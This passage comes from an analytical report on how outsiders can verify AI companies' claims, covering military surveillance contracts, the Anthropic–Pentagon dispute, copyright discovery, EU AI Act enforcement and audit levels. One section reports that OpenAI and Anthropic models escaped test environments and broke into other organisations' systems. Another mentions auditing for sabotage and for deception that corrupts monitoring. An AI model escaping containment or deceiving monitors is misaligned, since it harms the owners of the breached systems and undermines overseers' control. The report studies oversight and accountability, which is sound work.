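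Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in early June 2026, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* (2026). The findings had not changed. The company promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, and more ways for staff to report concerns. The Decoder points out that nobody examined the contents of the military's data. Microsoft therefore had good grounds for suspicion but did not establish what the files contained.

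It is also unclear whether the suspension stopped the surveillance. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft would not explain how it would keep the military from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft's summary cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies accept "any lawful use". Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful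 model could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

On March 3 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems. Anthropic's refusal prompted the decision, according to an appeals court order quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The same court upheld the decision on September 25 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

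The Pentagon's case suggests that a supplier can get into trouble merely for asking how a customer uses its model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's account of a Pentagon memorandum. In the memorandum, the Pentagon said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. According to S&P Global, the judge in a parallel case in California asked why questioning how things work would make anyone suspect a kill switch. That court set aside a separate designation in August, but other suppliers may still decide it is safer not to ask.

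Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no visibility into Claude, technical control over it or kill switch once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This answers the fear of sabotage well, but it also means that Anthropic cannot confirm that the Pentagon respected its bans. Two months earlier, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had reported that Anthropic claimed enough visibility into the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of its model. One of Axios' sources doubted this. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic based the earlier one on what Palantir and the Pentagon told it.

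### The terms OpenAI announced

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work two days after Amodei's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract, including wording added on March 2. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", subject to some limits, which the table compares with Anthropic's and Microsoft's.

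| Company | Restriction | How the company can check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No use that facilitates mass surveillance of civilians | Its own business records, but not customers' content | Microsoft |
| Anthropic | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | No visibility after deployment, by its own account | Bot Mutiny; Axios |
| Anthropic | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No visibility after deployment, by its own account | Bot Mutiny; Axios |
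| OpenAI | Not "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | Classifiers and staff with security clearance | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The same, plus control over where the models run | OpenAI |

OpenAI's surveillance clause explicitly covers commercially acquired data, the example that worried Amodei, but the word "intentionally" makes the clause harder to enforce. If an analyst searching foreigners' messages also collected thousands of Americans' messages, the Pentagon might not have broken the contract. To determine whether it had, an inspector would need to know what the analyst intended.

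The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to current standards even if the law or policy changes, but the wording it published specifies a dated version of only one document, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* reports that one company's agreement requires human oversight in certain situations. Nobody could check whether that requirement is met without knowing which situations it covers.

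OpenAI also relies on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. OpenAI can verify where its models run, so this is a much better safeguard than a promise about the customer's intentions. But a weapon with a network connection could presumably take instructions from a data centre. Fortune reported in February that Anthropic had built its restrictions into Claude as well as into its contracts. Such training may make the model refuse some requests, but Anthropic can't learn from it what happened to the others.

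OpenAI says its setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If that works, OpenAI can check the Pentagon's compliance itself, but the public still has to trust OpenAI. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it found a violation, but it doesn't promise to tell anyone about the violation.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of American operations in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab. Amnesty International reported that more than 150 people were killed, at least 120 of them children. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), the US military was choosing targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses Claude and other AI tools to propose and rank targets.

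Amodei told Bloomberg in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He still said that it had not violated Anthropic's policies, because he thought the principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web objects that Amodei couldn't know this without knowing how the military had used the model. He may have been reasoning from how Maven normally works. If its operators always have to approve a target, he had a fair reason to expect that a human had made the decision in this strike, but not to state it as fact.

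Records of what the software proposed, and who approved it and when, could settle the question, but the Pentagon controls the investigation. Amnesty International USA reports that a Senate committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings.

Even those records might not show whether human control was meaningful. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers can review targets at the same time, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Anthropic's ban covers weapons that remove humans from the decision "entirely", so the military would have complied even if an officer had approved a target after a glance at the screen.

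### The conflict between privacy and monitoring

Smith gave employees two principles for Microsoft's investigation: the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not access customers' content when it investigates. Microsoft may be able to follow both, but without looking at customers' content, it will find it very hard to show that it isn't providing technology for mass surveillance.

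The conflict is sharpest when a service neither keeps nor reads its customers' data. Its provider can say that it bans misuse and has not heard of any, but it cannot assure the public that none occurs. Privacy still matters, because the rule that protected Unit 8200's files also protects hospitals and journalists. Anthropic ended zero retention for its strongest models, which gave it a better basis for claims about misuse but requires customers to accept that it keeps their data.

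Automated classifiers can ease the conflict, because they can scan a request while the model handles it and keep only a warning. But somebody usually has to read what they flag. Suppose a military customer sends a million requests a day, of which 100 break the rules, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,090 requests, only 90 of them real violations. Even reading the flagged requests might not show which ones break the rules, because a request to summarise someone's movements over the past month looks the same whether that person is a foreign spy or an American protester.

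Aggregate statistics reveal less about individuals and can still expose large-scale misuse. According to +972 Magazine, Unit 8200 could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects before it used Azure. If 200 million hours of audio had come from 50,000 suspects, each would have averaged 4,000 hours of calls, or more than five months nonstop. The data may not all have been audio or come from that unit, but a total this large would have justified asking the ministry about it. Statistics would be much less useful for detecting misuse of a language model, because a few thousand requests could produce files on hundreds of people and look like ordinary office work.

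Alternatively, the customer could keep a log of every request and its purpose, and give the provider a daily cryptographic commitment to the log, which would expose any later rewriting. If the provider had handled 10,000 requests and the log contained 9,400, an investigator would know that some were missing. The customer could still lie about what a request was for. And if the model ran on the customer's own machines, the provider would have no count to compare with the log.

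An audit clause could give the provider or an outside inspector the right to see such a log. Microsoft invited Israel's defence ministry to show that it had complied with the terms, but only after deciding to disable the services. A contract could require evidence of compliance every year. But powerful customers may refuse, and a supplier that insists could lose their business. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Anthropic's case, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

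Inspectors with security clearance could read the classified requests and ask analysts what they were for. OpenAI says it will have cleared engineers and safety researchers working with the Pentagon. These staff can contribute to a public assurance only if they are allowed to report what they find. In letters published by Senator Warner's office (2026), six senators asked companies including OpenAI and xAI whether cleared staff had a way to report misuse to executives without clearance, and whether any contract limited what the companies could tell Congress. If staff can't alert those executives, an engineer could discover illegal surveillance while the company's chief executive unknowingly made false denials.

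## Who can inspect a developer from the inside?

Engineers with security clearance can look inside a developer but may be unable to tell the public what they find. The same can be true of others, because companies and courts tend to grant deep access only on condition of secrecy. The table compares the main routes to inside access.

| Route | What it can reach | Who pays | What the public learns | If the company refuses |
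|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency subpoena | Documents and testimony about a suspected violation | Taxpayers, and the company for its own costs | Usually nothing before a complaint or settlement | The agency has to ask a court to enforce its demand |
| Court discovery | Documents, data and testimony relevant to a lawsuit | Mostly each side for its own costs | Filings and rulings, often redacted | A judge can order disclosure and punish disobedience |
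| EU inspection | Information about compliance, and the model itself | Taxpayers, and the company for its own costs | Little, unless the regulator acts | The regulator can fine the company |
| Contracted auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The developer or a charity, in most cases | Whatever the contract allows | The auditor can report the refusal or withdraw |
| Employee | Whatever they come across at work | The employee, who risks their job | Depends on whom they tell | The company can't refuse, but it may retaliate |

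### What two copyright lawsuits uncovered

Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. This process, called discovery, has given outsiders some of their closest looks at training data.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission. OpenAI let experts for the Times and other newspapers search its training data on two virtual machines, which are isolated computers simulated in software. In a parallel suit by book authors, the parties agreed to stricter rules. Inspectors had to work in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, and could not bring recording devices.

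These arrangements protect trade secrets well, but they leave the company in charge of the inspectors' equipment. In November 2024, after the newspapers' experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the experts' work on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original file names and folders, so the experts had to redo a lot of the work. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a system change that the newspapers had requested. An inspector with a separate copy of the search results would not have had to rely on either explanation.

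The newspapers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with users' identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, but another judge upheld the order in January 2026. A protective order limits who may read the conversations and for what purpose, but none of the users had agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read them.

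Even if none of the 20 million conversations repeated an article, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3,000 conversations in every 20 billion.

Discovery in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors, revealed how Anthropic had obtained its books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. According to the ruling, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept some after deciding not to train on them. It later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works.

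The settlement came with a searchable list of those works, so authors can look up a particular book. The Stanford researchers found that no current policy requires this kind of answer about a particular item. But the list shows which books Anthropic downloaded, not which ones it trained on. A book's absence also doesn't show that Anthropic never had it, because the list excludes works without a timely copyright registration.

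Discovery is powerful because a judge can fine a company that hides evidence, tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable, or even decide the case against the company. But discovery is available only to someone with a plausible legal claim and enough money to pursue it. A customer who merely suspects that a developer trained on a contract may never reach that stage. And if the case settles, most of the evidence usually stays secret.

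### What the EU can demand

When a company resists, an American agency has to go to court. The FTC did so when OkCupid's owner withheld documents, and California may have to in its dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas. The European Commission has a quicker remedy. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

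*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for any information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access, or intentionally or negligently giving a misleading answer.

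The Commission can test some public denials by asking the developer about them. Suppose a developer says on its website that its models can't leave their test environment, then repeats the claim to the Commission. If the claim is false, a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. California's SB 53 caps the penalty for a false statement at $1 million per violation.

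*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's tests, which helps to keep the test questions out of the next model's training data.

The Commission's powers still have large gaps. It can ask only about compliance with the Act, and a broken promise not to train on business customers' files may not violate the Act, although privacy regulators have separate powers over personal data. The implementing regulation also protects business secrets and doesn't require the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds. The Commission normally has to impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of its end if it continued. An investigation restarts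 that period, up to a limit of ten years. OkCupid's alleged transfer of photos stayed secret for four years and ten months, so under this rule an investigator would have had two months to start.

Staffing may be an even tighter limit. According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 employees in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more. Outside experts are scarce too. Many of the people best qualified to inspect a leading model have probably worked for the company that made it, and the Commission has to consider any contracts experts have had with developers in the past 12 months when choosing them.

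### The research exemption

The first test of these powers concerns the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the Commission's inquiry in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

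Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exempts both incidents, because they happened during tests.

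In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) reads the exemption more narrowly, arguing that it ends once a developer starts using a model internally, even if the developer never releases it. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Pistillo also argues that a second exemption, for models built and used solely for scientific research, would not cover research aimed at improving products, but acknowledges that the line between the two kinds of research is blurry and that the law on internal use is unsettled.

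On this reading, OpenAI would have a weaker case for the exemption for testing before release if its staff were already using the main model behind the Hugging Face attack for ordinary work than if the model had only been used in tests. But the Commission would also need a connection to the EU, such as staff in Europe who used the model or its output. The exemption seems a poor fit for any Claude model that was already on sale when it escaped.

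The Commission could also rely on the duty to reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, which the EU's code of practice for developers interprets as including the period before release. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is plausible for a model that the developer later released, but harder to make for one it never intended to release. If the exemption does protect such models, the Commission will have its weakest powers over the models that outsiders know least about.

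### How much access does an auditor need?

Many outside testers have black-box access, which means they can send a model prompts and read its answers but can't look inside. Casper, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. With white-box access to the weights and internal calculations, an auditor can attack the model more effectively and train it further to reveal hidden abilities. With what they call outside-the-box access, an auditor can examine the training data, code, documents and results of internal tests.

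*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it shows how the system behaves. This is right for claims about output. Reuters' reporters needed only ordinary accounts to show that Grok's safeguards didn't work. But for checking a claim about training data, even the weights are a poor substitute for records, and white-box access often doesn't include the data.

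*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), adds a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues give rough, very uncertain estimates of what the levels cost.

| Level | Length and cost | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment |
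| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | The developer's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Undisclosed training runs |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Smaller runs, and deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The developer kept to agreed limits on training, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

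They consider METR's review of Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage risks one of the first audits at level 1. They recommend level 1 for all leading AI systems and level 2 for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if investment began soon.

The levels help show what verifying a negative claim would require. A level 1 audit could support a limited claim about what a model can't do. Verifying "We do not train on your data" would require at least level 3, because at level 2 the auditor still assumes that the company isn't hiding any training. Even level 3 might not be enough, since training a small model on one customer's files can take a few minutes on a single chip.

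A developer could also pass an audit of its best-known product while running a riskier model elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness" and want auditors to examine the whole company. They think auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors may do, when a company withholds information without a good reason. That would give auditors some power, but only if customers or regulators took notice of the result.

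Most auditors currently depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. Even if payment can't depend on the findings, an auditor may still hope for another contract from the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund audits instead, but don't choose among these because there is little evidence on which works best.

### What certificates leave out

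Companies often answer questions about data by pointing to a certificate. The most common in the United States is a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines a company's controls, such as limits on who can open customers' files. The examination always covers security, but the company decides whether to include privacy and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls as of a certain date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. The company pays for the report and usually shows it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

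A SOC 2 report can be good evidence that few employees were able to read customers' files. It doesn't show that no model was trained on those files, unless the company made that promise part of the examination and the accountants tested the relevant controls. Even then, the accountants would have tested samples, not searched every training run.

ISO 42001, an international AI standard published in 2023, covers how a company manages AI, not the AI itself. To certify a company, an outside body checks that it has policies, assigns responsibilities and assesses risks. A company could meet the standard and still sell a model that produces content the company advertises that it does not produce, provided it had a proper process for managing that risk.

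Some testing companies, such as UL Solutions, will verify a specific marketing claim for a fee and license a mark that the seller can display. This comes closest to what a sceptical customer wants, because the certificate is about the claim itself. But the seller chooses which claim to submit and how to word it, and need not advertise a failed result. The method suits claims that a laboratory can test, such as "this device works without an internet connection", but would be little help in verifying a claim about everything a company has ever trained.

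### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal things that no auditor thought to ask about, as leaks about Unit 8200 did after Microsoft's first review found nothing.

Speaking up can cost employees money. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. Even without such an agreement, an employee who gives confidential documents to a newspaper may have little legal protection.

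SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers from retaliation only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on the investigation.

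SB 53 would not protect a sales manager who found out that the company was training on customers' contracts. An older California law might, since it protects any employee who tells a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. If the company also misled its shareholders, the manager could go to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. None of these laws gives the manager a general right to tell the affected customers.

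The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees nationwide, and would protect reports about security weaknesses, violations of federal law and serious dangers to the public. Companies could not make workers sign these rights away. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

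### Could the law require better evidence?

The FTC can already demand the evidence behind a claim, but a company that expects no investigation has little reason to organise that evidence in advance. A law could require an evidence file for every negative claim, setting out the claim's scope, the tests or records behind it and the known exceptions. EU law does something similar for cosmetics. Makers must keep a file on each product, including proof of its claimed effects where appropriate, and show it to regulators on request. An AI developer could also publish a cryptographic commitment to its file, so that it couldn't improve the evidence after a complaint.

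Standard wording would make such files easier to compare. In the United States, food labelled "gluten-free" must contain less than 20 parts per million of gluten. The same limit applies to "no gluten" and "without gluten", so manufacturers can't avoid it by rewording the label. A regulator could similarly define "no training on customer data" to cover safety classifiers and synthetic data. But while food can be tested for gluten in a laboratory, someone would still have to inspect the developer's records to check a claim about training.

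A duty to correct would require a company to withdraw a claim promptly and tell the people who relied on it. Anthropic corrected its count of escapes from three to four without such a duty, but only because it had kept searching. The duty should cover what a reasonable search would have found as well as what the company knew, because otherwise it would reward companies that didn't look.

None of this would work without penalties for obstruction, because a company with something to hide would otherwise gain by delaying. The EU's approach seems better than the American one here, because in the EU a refusal is itself a violation and the regulator doesn't first have to prove what the missing documents contain.

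Companies would object to the cost, with some justification. A $1 million audit is trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. An evidence file would be much cheaper, particularly for a company that already had the evidence when it made its claim. A law could also reserve full audits for the largest developers, as SB 53 does with its heavier duties.

The trade secrets objection is weaker. The copyright suits show that outsiders can inspect training data without publishing it, although every additional inspector is another possible leak. Auditors who favor the developers they inspect are a more serious danger, because a friendly audit could make a false claim more convincing. A regulator could reduce that danger by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a levy on developers, but it would also have to check their work.

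The hardest objection to answer is that companies would stop making negative claims or make them vaguer, which securities law and SB 53 already encourage. Competition would limit this for business customers, who can refuse to buy without a firm answer, but individual users have much less bargaining power. A law could instead require every large developer to answer a fixed list of questions, with "we decline to say" as a permitted answer, so that customers could at least see who had declined.
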